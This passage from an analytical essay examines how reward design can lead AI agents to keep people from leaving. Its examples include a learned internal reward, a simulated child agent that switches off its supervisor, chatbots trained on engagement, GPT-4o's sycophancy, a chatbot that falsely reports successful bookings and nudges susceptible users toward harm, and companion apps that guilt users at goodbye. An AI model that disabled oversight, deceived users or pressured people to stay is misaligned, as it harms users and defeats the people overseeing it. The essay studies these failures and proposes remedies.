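The internal reward also helped the agent learn to handle new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and let them learn for another 6,000 episodes in grids with five. They compared these agents with a "frozen" agent, which stopped learning when the caregiver left, and an "oracle", which learned in the new grids from the caregiver's real rewards. The agent with the internal reward did significantly better than the frozen one and not significantly worse than the oracle. But with only ten runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest gap between the agent and the oracle.

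The reward carried over better than the policy, probably because it is simpler. Extra obstacles change the route to the green square, but the square is still worth 0.4. The network only has to evaluate one action at a time, while the policy has to get a whole sequence right.

In another task, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping. A boulder blocked a second agent's way to the green square. The learner had to pick up the boulder and move it, and it earned the social reward when the second agent reached the square. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary learner soon stopped helping, while the one with the internal reward kept helping in new grids.

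Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a caregiver might more naturally give praise as soon as the boulder is out of the way. Their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues analyse. With an internal reward, the learner would keep that mistaken goal after the caregiver had gone.

### When the substitute is poorly trained

Each doubling of the feedback data cut the network's error to about a tenth. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on one twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly rewarded.

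A small error is enough to cause this. A route with four moves forward and two turns earns 0.22 in six steps, or about 0.037 per step. If the network wrongly predicted 0.04 for turning on the spot, a tenth of the reward for the square, the agent would earn more per step by spinning. The problem would not show up as a drop in its internal reward, because the loops increase that reward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the drawbacks of a little more feedback would outweigh its benefits. Applying this rule requires someone to compare the learner's internal reward with the caregiver's judgement, because the learner can't measure the difference by itself.

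Some agents are more cautious. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never observed. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, train several reward models and improve the policy against the least favourable one. This caution should make unfamiliar loops less attractive, but it can also lead an agent to pass over good actions that nobody has judged.

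### If the agent could keep the caregiver there

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the caregiver leaves on a fixed schedule that the agent can't influence. But they define P as depending on the state, so an agent that could change the relevant part of the state could also change P. The following calculation extends their model to such an agent and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose Anna's praise gives the robot an average reward of 0.5 per step while she is at home, she leaves for good with probability 0.2 after each step, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the robot's expected return when she is free to leave with its expected return when it can keep her at home, as in the exit-blocking calculation for the shop robot.

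| Internal reward per step after she leaves | Return if she is free to go | Return if she can't leave | Most the robot would give up to keep her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitute) | 1.8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 (too low) | 4.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (accurate) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 (too high) | 5.6 | 5 | 0 |

Without an internal reward as a substitute, the robot has a strong incentive to keep Anna at home, even though its designers never rewarded her presence directly. An accurate internal reward removes that incentive, because the robot receives the same reward whether or not she is there. If the internal reward is a fifth too low, a fifth of the incentive remains.

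If the internal reward is a fifth too high, the robot gets more reward once Anna has gone, and it would give up as much as 0.4 in reward to make her leave at once. Overestimates may be more troublesome than underestimates because the policy steers the agent towards whatever the network overrates, as happened with the looping agent. Given the choice, that agent might have preferred the caregiver to stay away.

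Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested something close to this choice. Their simulated robot waters plants on a 10 by 10 grid, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. At each step it can ask someone to monitor it. Monitoring costs 0.2 and lets the robot see its reward for that step. The robot's behaviour depended on how it treated rewards it couldn't see:

- When it counted them as zero, it asked for monitoring all the time.
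- When it ignored the steps without a visible reward, it asked only while watering.
- When it learned a model of the reward, it soon stopped asking and did the job better than the other two.

If a hidden reward counts as zero, watering a dry plant is worth nothing without a monitor and 0.8 with one, so the robot has a reason to give up some reward to be monitored. That reason applies only while it is watering, so its constant requests went beyond what its reward justified. The experiment supports the calculation for Anna, because the agent gave up some reward for supervision when the rest depended on being supervised, and stopped once it had a good substitute. Asking for a monitor is much milder than keeping someone at home. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an earlier paper on the same framework, suggests a version nearer to Anna's case, in which an agent could observe its reward by asking a human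 expert, whose location could be part of the state.

The green-square grids look the same whether or not the caregiver is there, but a real person like Anna is visible. The robot has also stored praise only from times when she was at home, so its data don't show whether tidying an empty flat deserves a reward. If the network predicts too little reward for this, the robot will stop tidying when she leaves and will have a reason to keep her from leaving.

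The other complication arises if the robot also has a presence reward, β. A learned substitute can replace a reward for good work, but it can't make a presence reward harmless without also making it useless. If the network learns to predict β only when a person is in view, the robot still loses β per step when nobody is there, so it still has a reason to keep Anna from leaving. If the network predicts β for an empty flat too, that reason disappears, but so does any reason to go near people.

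### When the supervisor costs the agent reward

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) simulated an agent that could get rid of its supervisor. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh argues that the AI must first learn care as a child, so he calls the learning network the child and the supervising network the mother. The child chooses between bringing water to thirsty people and doing a task of its own. Serving someone earns the child a token of thanks worth 3. If the child proposes something harmful, the mother acts in its place and the child's own reward ends.

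Balogh then gave the child an action that switches the mother off, after which nothing interrupts its reward. With the paper's settings, switching her off earns the child more reward whenever the thanks are worth less than about 82 per cent of the reward for the child's own task. When that task was worth 6, in all five runs the child often switched her off.

In a variant, the mother corrected the child's mistakes without ending its reward. The child then almost never switched her off, but it didn't learn to help, because she did the work for it. Whether the child kept the mother depended on whether she was useful to it or reduced its reward.

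Balogh also tested whether good behaviour survives the mother's departure, using a veto instead of an internal reward. The child learns to score each action by its effect on the people concerned, and it may choose only actions that score at least one half, if there are any. Its own reward can't change the scores. After the mother left, Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60, and in five runs the child did no avoidable harm.

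Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal reward gives no such protection, because it is added to the rewards from the surroundings. A reward of 1 for going somewhere else could outweigh a green square worth 0.4. But the veto depends on demanding conditions. Balogh's child lived in a tiny world, had a correct model of it, and had learned all the scores to within a set margin before the mother left.

The veto also fails if the scores are wrong. In one trial, the child gained a new action called "hide", which earned a high reward and was always reported as fine. A child that learned its scores from those reports hid at almost every step and did 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reports showed none. A child that learned from people's observed condition did only the unavoidable harm.

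In another trial, Balogh mixed in a second teacher that approved of everything. With 40 per cent of the weight on this teacher, the scores began to permit harmful actions after 27 updates. At this and higher weights, an observer who watched only the child's behaviour would have seen little or nothing wrong until 129 to 535 updates after the safeguard failed, when the child's policy found the newly permitted action.

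## Chatbots and feeds trained to keep their users

The company that runs a chatbot knows when each user leaves and whether they come back. Its records detect a user's presence more reliably than a robot's camera does. They measure engagement, which is how much a user interacts with a system, and retention, which is whether the user returns. Companies have published methods that use both measures as rewards, and have tested them on live users.

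### From a log file to a reward

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company turned its logs into a reward:

1. The app records whether the user wrote again after each response and whether they pressed a button to get a different one.
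2. These records become labels. In the simplest version, the last response in a conversation gets a 0 and every earlier response gets a 1.
3. A small language model, the scorer, learns to predict the label from the response and the conversation before it.
4. The chatbot writes four candidate responses, and the app sends the one with the highest predicted score.

The last step makes the app favour whichever response is most likely to keep the user there, much as a presence reward would, but it doesn't train the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues describe the method as a first step towards training the chatbot on the same scores by reinforcement learning.

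The simplest labels give a reply a 1 if the user writes back and a 0 if not, so every goodbye counts as a failure. If a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies "Sleep well", the user will probably write nothing more. If it replies "Wait, there's something I haven't told you", the user may ask what it is.

Selection can then make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose one in 20 of the chatbot's candidate replies to a goodbye is clinging, and the scorer always scores clinging replies highest. With four candidates, the user receives a clinging reply 1 − 0.95⁴ of the time, or 18.5 per cent. With 16 candidates, this rises to 56 per cent. These figures are calculated from the method, and the paper reports nothing about farewells.

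Chai tested three scorers for 30 days on separate groups of new users. The company used at least 10,000 people per group for such tests. The table shows the company's own results, relative to the same chatbot without a scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Mean conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
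| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. They are also relative, so a 30 per cent gain could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 1.3 instead of 1. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, but the largest gain in the results tables is 51 per cent. The paper is visibly a draft, with some results still marked "X".

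The scorer that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Companies may therefore end up with quite different chatbots depending on whether they reward long conversations or retention.

### A feed that counts the hours until users return

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used retention as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) treats the recommender as the agent. Each time a user requests videos, eight models predict how the user will respond to each candidate, for example by watching to the end, liking it or commenting. The agent chooses how much weight to give each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

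When the user closes the app, a clock starts, and it stops when they open the app again. If T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second and so on, the agent learns to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The agent is thus penalised for the time users spend away from the app. The discount factor γ is 0.95 per session, so the twentieth absence still counts 38 per cent as much as the first. In a simulator built from user logs, a basic version of the agent that considered only the next absence brought users back after 2.001 days on average. When that version also counted later absences, with γ at 0.9, the average fell only slightly, to 1.961 days.

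The full system is also rewarded for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares. Cai and colleagues report that, in a live test against another method of tuning the weights, users opened the app 0.45 per cent more often after about 100 days. Next-day retention rose by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. The company considers gains of this size significant on a platform as large as its own. These figures show the improvement over the other tuning method, not the total effect of designing a feed to keep people.

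Companies still train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of social chatbots that developers repeatedly improved using feedback and live tests. One version raised the depth of engagement by 18.2 per cent and its breadth by 4.47 per cent. For another version, a scoring model trained on user traffic rated the new chatbot's responses higher more than 70 per cent of the time, but real engagement fell. The chatbot had learned to get high scores from a model that only approximated what users would do.

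### What models learn from users' approval

Companies also collect ratings from users. Ratings reward approval rather than presence, but a model can earn approval in harmful ways too. To find out what models would learn from ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In most tests, a second model read each conversation and rated the chatbot's response from 1 to 10 as the user might. In each of several rounds, training made the top-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the bottom sixteenth less likely.

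In one task, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, gambling or theft, and it learned to encourage them to give in when they rewarded it for doing so.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the rest rated good advice more highly. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background information, such as a tendency to rely heavily on the therapist.

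The other 98 per cent of users gave so little protection because the chatbot could personalise its replies. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in reward with a susceptible user and loses l with anyone else. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the harmful reply would increase average reward only if 0.02g exceeded 0.98l, so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can give the harmful reply only to susceptible users, and any gain is enough.

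The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip.

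The experiment used no real people, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can teach manipulation, but it doesn't test whether rewarding retention teaches a chatbot to hold on to its users.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy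 in check. OpenAI didn't report the effect of the ratings alone.

The update had passed its automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

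OpenAI says its A/B tests look at usage patterns as well as ratings. In a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users of the test version were more likely to return daily, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that version too eager to keep conversations going. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

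If this reporting is right, retention affected which model people received, even though OpenAI doesn't list it among the training rewards. Choosing between versions of a model is like Chai's choosing between responses, but on a larger scale. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, makes this argument about the whole industry, though its claim that companies mainly measure retention is partly a guess.

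The commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to the Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

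De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. 200 times on each of six apps, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether each reply used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint at something the user would miss, or a refusal to let them go.

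PolyBuzz did so in 59 per cent of replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The abstract reports a rate of 37 per cent for "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated and the average excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate was 31 per cent.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, including a neutral one, and the participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with the neutral one reworded, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

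| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

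All five forms of pressure prolonged the conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages in response to each form, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a pressuring reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as if the chatbot might be offended.

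The last column suggests what different rewards would teach. Training a system on conversation length would reward all five forms of pressure. Training it on retention over a month would discourage grabbing and pleading, if people really quit as they said they would, but the system could keep using the hint. Obvious neediness is therefore weak evidence that a company trained its chatbot for retention.

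Long-term users also describe gentler ways that companion chatbots keep them engaged. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. When one user left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear about his day that night. A friend might say the same, so such remarks are harder to classify than a plea to stay.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation the message came. But users who are already absorbed may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing, so the romantic messages may not have caused the extra length.

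### Training, effect and attachment

Whether a company trained a system on retention, whether the system's outputs prolong use, and whether it is attached to its user are separate questions. The Chai and Kuaishou papers are good evidence that companies have used engagement and retention as rewards, and their live tests suggest that this increased use. The farewell experiments show that certain replies prolong conversations, whatever produced them. Chai is the only company in both sets of evidence, and its app used the least pressure of the five that used any. Chai's methods may have changed by 2025, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that selecting for engagement explains the differences between apps.

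Clinging language may instead come from the text that a chatbot learned from. Lovers in novels beg each other to stay, and Chai fine-tuned its 2023 chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Character.ai users can also create their own characters, and one described as a jealous partner might object to a goodbye without being trained to retain users. Developers may have written similar instructions themselves. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine the cause, and Williams and colleagues are similarly uncertain how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much from the original training text.

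To separate these causes, researchers would have to send the same farewells to the same model, with the same instructions, before and after training it to retain users. The causes can also combine. In the earlier calculation, the clinging reply came from the text the chatbot had learned from, and selection made it common.

There is much less evidence that any of these systems is attached to a user. The apps produced pleas to stay after four messages, in new conversations or with new accounts, so a shared history can't explain these pleas, even though they look like resistance to separation. Chatbots also don't ordinarily have to choose between users, so ordinary use can't show whether they prefer one. A better test would compare a chatbot's farewells to a long-standing user and to a new one with the same profile and recent messages. The therapy chatbot treated some people differently because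 of their traits, not because of any history with them.

Kuaishou's recommender was rewarded when users returned, but it could only reorder videos and could not plead with anyone.

Users could become attached to a chatbot whether or not it is attached to anyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a companion's simulated distress makes leaving harder because it appeals both to the user's wish to look after someone and to their own need for comfort. Guilt explained none of the effect in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but those participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

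### Whether coming back shows that people benefit

Companies have a reasonable argument for rewarding retention. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back more often, and Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction. People can stop using an app that disappoints them, and their behavior may be more informative than their survey answers.

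Some of the evidence supports this, at least for retention. Chai's scorer for unwanted responses barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as the scorer that predicted further messages. People may have come back because the chatbot annoyed them less. The farewell experiments also suggest that a reward for retention would discourage the most aggressive pleas, which a reward for conversation length would encourage.

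But retention doesn't always distinguish a harmful tactic from a good service. Hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people talking without making them enjoy it or want to quit. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a stronger example, because users liked it and reportedly came back more often, but OpenAI judged it unsafe. Some successes also lower retention, such as when someone who turned to a companion chatbot out of loneliness makes friends and stops using it.

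Studies of people who use AI companions report both benefits and harms. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which had follow-up data from 439 people, found that sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. People who were already becoming isolated may have been more likely to keep using chatbots, so this doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the decline, but it is evidence against treating continued use as a sign of benefit. *Frictionless Love* (2026) reports that companions gave users support and intimacy, but also describes distraction, stress and patterns consistent with behavioural addiction.

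Companion chatbots may not be especially habit-forming for most people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to use a chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 people said they had continued with the chatbot for at least a few days, and 6 were still using it. For the word games, 40 had continued and 26 were still playing. This is reassuring about the typical user, though averages could hide a small group who find it hard to stop. If continued use were taken as a measure of benefit, word games would rank well above the chatbot, but these figures don't measure how either group felt.

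### Rules on prolonging use

American states have begun to regulate these products. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced across the country that year, 16 of which became law. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, every state law on companion chatbots requires reminders that the user is talking to an AI, in some states every three hours. California's law, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety and reporting duties (JD Supra, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*).

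Reminding users that they are talking to an AI probably does little to counter pressure to stay when they try to leave. The participants in the farewell experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, and the pressure still worked.

Washington State's law, *ESHB 2225*, deals more directly with designs that prolong use, but only for minors. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a young user. According to the National Law Review, examples include excessive praise and prompting a child to come back for more support, and the law allows private lawsuits.

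Other states have considered similar limits. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* reports that New York lawmakers approved restrictions on features that may make minors emotionally dependent. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* reports that California's governor vetoed one bill on manipulative features in 2025 and that two more had each passed one chamber by mid-2026. A pending Illinois bill would ban manipulative engagement features in companion products unless an adult user turned them on.

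A California State Assembly committee analysis defines sycophantic behaviour as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because the definition includes "effect", a regulator wouldn't need to prove what a company intended or know what reward it had used, and the definition could cover flattery that a chatbot had copied from novels.

An effect still has to be measured, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers one way to do it. A language model checks transcripts for cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that serve no particular task. The method doesn't count such behaviour if the user explicitly asked for a companion. Like the Illinois exception for adults, this respects people's choices, but it would also exempt a companion app that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

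## Limiting the reward so that people remain free to leave

Laws against manipulative engagement restrict what a finished product may do to keep its users. A designer can also act earlier, by changing the reward so that the agent gains little or nothing by keeping people. One test case is the shop robot, which earns 10 for handing over a part, after which the customer leaves. With a large enough presence reward, it earned more by stalling her or holding the door shut.

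### Charging the robot when people leave

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add a reward that guides learning without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. For the shop robot, Φ is b when a customer is in the shop and 0 when the shop is empty. With b = 3 and γ = 0.9, the robot gains 2.7 when a customer comes in, loses 0.3 for each step she stays, and loses 3 when she leaves.

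Handing over the part at once is now worth 10 − b, or 7. Stalling forever earns −(1 − γ)b per step, which adds up to −b, or −3. The difference is 10 for any b and γ, the same as with no reward for presence. Stalling is worth −3 whether the customer walks out with probability 0.2 after each step or can't leave. The robot would therefore give up no reward to block the exit, whereas with a plain presence reward of 3 per step it would have given up 19.3.

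The method works because the extra rewards cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent enters that state, then subtracts it on the next step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change how the policies rank. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the problem this solves with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles without reaching its goal because it lost no reward for riding away. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some steps of a circle can still earn a positive reward under shaping, but circling can't raise the discounted total.

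Ng, Harada and Russell prove that any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. They also prove a converse, that for any added reward without this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes the wrong behaviour optimal. A plain presence reward does not have this form, and it does harm in the quiet shop. It does no harm where a bus timetable decides when the customer leaves, which is consistent with the converse because that result applies only when the designer can assume nothing about the environment.

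The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **The same discount factor.** The shaping term must use the agent's own γ. If the designer leaves γ out, so that the robot gains b on arrival and loses b on departure, stalling for ever is worth 0 and finishing is worth 10 − b. With b above 10, the robot never finishes.
- **A bounded potential.** *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* assumes this for tasks that go on for ever. A potential of b or 0 meets it.
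- **No potential at the end.** If training consists of separate episodes, Φ must be 0 in every final state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Suppose an episode ends at closing time, b is 12, and the software still counts a customer in the shop at that moment. One step before closing, serving her is worth 10 − 12 = −2, while keeping her in is worth 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2. The robot keeps her in.
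- **A certain end, if there is no discounting.** With γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state from which no more reward is available.

The guarantee also means that the shaping reward can help the robot learn but can't give it a lasting preference for company. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with the shaping reward learns exactly as if it had no such reward but started with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. The shop robot in effect starts with b as its estimate of the value of a customer's presence, and experience then corrects that estimate.

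That correction can take a long time. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Suppose b is 30, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot always takes the action with the higher estimate. Each step of stalling lowers the estimate for stalling by 1 per cent, so the robot needs about 110 steps before the estimate falls below 10, the true value of serving the customer. If its designers stop the learning too early, it may stall for ever. If b is 10, one such step is enough.

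In his slides, Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to each state's true value, which for a waiting customer is 10. Each step of stalling then gives the robot an immediate reward of −1. Without shaping, stalling would earn 0, and the robot would learn that stalling was a mistake only after it had tried serving someone. With a well-chosen potential for presence, the robot learns to let people go sooner.

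Shaping would also stop a robot from gaining by staring at a portrait that its detector mistakes for a person. But a robot rewarded only for the presence of people, like Lathuilière and colleagues' robot head, would then be indifferent between looking at people and looking at the wall. A designer who wants a robot to keep people company has to reward that in some other way.

### A need for company that can be satisfied

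One way to limit the reward is to reward company only up to a point. Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT, had a social drive with a preferred range of contact. *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (Breazeal, 1998) describes an early version, in which the drive is a number that drifts towards an extreme labelled "lonely" when the robot has no face-to-face contact. Contact brings the number back, but a person who comes too close or moves too much pushes it towards the opposite extreme.

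The robot looks for faces when the drive is near the lonely end and avoids them when it is near the other end. Breazeal (2003) explains that a person's presence keeps the drive in balance only if the contact has the right intensity. With the plain presence reward, an empty view is always a loss, but for this robot it is a loss when the robot is seeking people and a success when it is trying to escape from them.

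The preferred range limits how much contact Kismet seeks, but not how it gets that contact. When Kismet goes a long time without something it needs, its face shows sorrow, an expression Breazeal intended to draw people's attention. In the 1998 paper, she hoped the robot would learn to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives.

In the early version, the robot also went to sleep if a drive reached its extreme and nobody helped, which returned all its drives to their preferred ranges. This may be the most useful part of the design for someone who wants to leave, because the robot stops signaling for help even if nobody comes back. However, Breazeal's early tests provide little evidence about learning agents, because the robot did not learn and a person supplied its input by moving sliders on a screen.

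To make a learning agent behave like this, a designer needs a reward that depends on how far the agent is from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose one for needs such as food and warmth:

r = D(before) − D(after)

D is the distance from the set point. An animal short of water earns reward by drinking, but loses reward if it keeps drinking once it has enough. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending the theory to social rewards remains a challenge, so applying it here to the company of people goes beyond their paper.

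Their reward is the shaping term without the γ, with Φ = −D. Putting the γ back shows what the difference amounts to:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, so it can't affect which policy is best. The rest is a penalty at every step for being away from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin reach the same result by adding up a whole sequence of rewards, and conclude that maximising this reward also minimises the discounted distance from the set point. If γ is 1, the penalty disappears and the agent gains nothing by satisfying its need sooner.

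Suppose the shop robot's D has one fixed value while the customer is there and another after she leaves. Serving her is worth 10 + D(with her) − D(alone), and stalling forever is worth 0 because nothing changes.

| Robot's need for company | D with her | D alone | Serving at once | Stalling for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Strong | 0 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| Already exceeded | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

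A set point limits clinging but doesn't remove it. The robot with a strong need still stalls, and if the customer is free to walk out, it would give up as much as 2 in reward to lock the door. This amount doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, whereas under the plain presence reward it rose steeply with γ. If the same robot had no job to do and someone was leaving with probability 0.2 per step, it would give up about 8.6 at γ = 0.9, and never more than 12.

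Too much contact creates the opposite problem. The robot in the last row gains 5 as soon as the customer leaves, whether or not she has her part. If finding the part would take another 11 steps, the reward of 15 for serving her is worth 4.7 now, after discounting, so the robot would gain more by sending her away.

The robot with a strong need stalls the customer even though its need is fully met, because it can predict what will happen when the customer leaves. Keramati and Gutkin treat this kind of foresight as a strength of their theory. They model an experiment in which rats received a signal before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature shrank as the rats learned to warm themselves in response to the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent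 learned the same response. A household robot might likewise learn to block the hallway when Anna reaches for her coat, before it lacks company.

A robot would probably cling most to people who visit rarely. Keramati and Gutkin choose the shape of D so that a reward is larger when the need is greater. If D is the square of the shortfall, a unit of contact earns a robot a reward of 7 when it is four units short (16 − 9) and 1 when it is one unit short.

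An ordinary bonus for contact would also weaken the limit. With a squared D, Keramati and Gutkin show that a fixed bonus T for each intake of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). They use this to explain why animals overeat very tasty food. A company that added a bonus of 3 per unit of contact would raise its robot's set point by 1.5 units. The robot would still have a limit, but people would have to stay longer to reach it.

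### Rewarding people's range of choice

Instead of limiting the agent's need for people, a designer can reward it for what people are able to do, including leave. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to widen the choices of another simulated agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals. They measured choice in three ways:

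- The first measure counts the states the leader could reach within n steps.
- The second uses entropy, which also takes account of how likely each state is. Four equally likely states score 2 bits, and a single certain state scores 0.
- The third looks only one step ahead and measures how unpredictable the leader's next action is.

In one test, the leader could reach an apple only through a door that stayed open while the helper stood on a switch. The helper received no reward for the apple. When it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards, it went to the switch and stayed there.

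In a second test the door was always open, and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. The helper was rewarded for the leader's freedom, but with a short look-ahead and a discount factor of 0.7, it learned to block the entrance because the leader would have few moves in the corridor. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, enough to cover the whole grid, the helper stayed clear. A household robot with a short look-ahead could similarly block Anna's way when she sets off for an eight-hour flight, because she would have few options until the plane lands.

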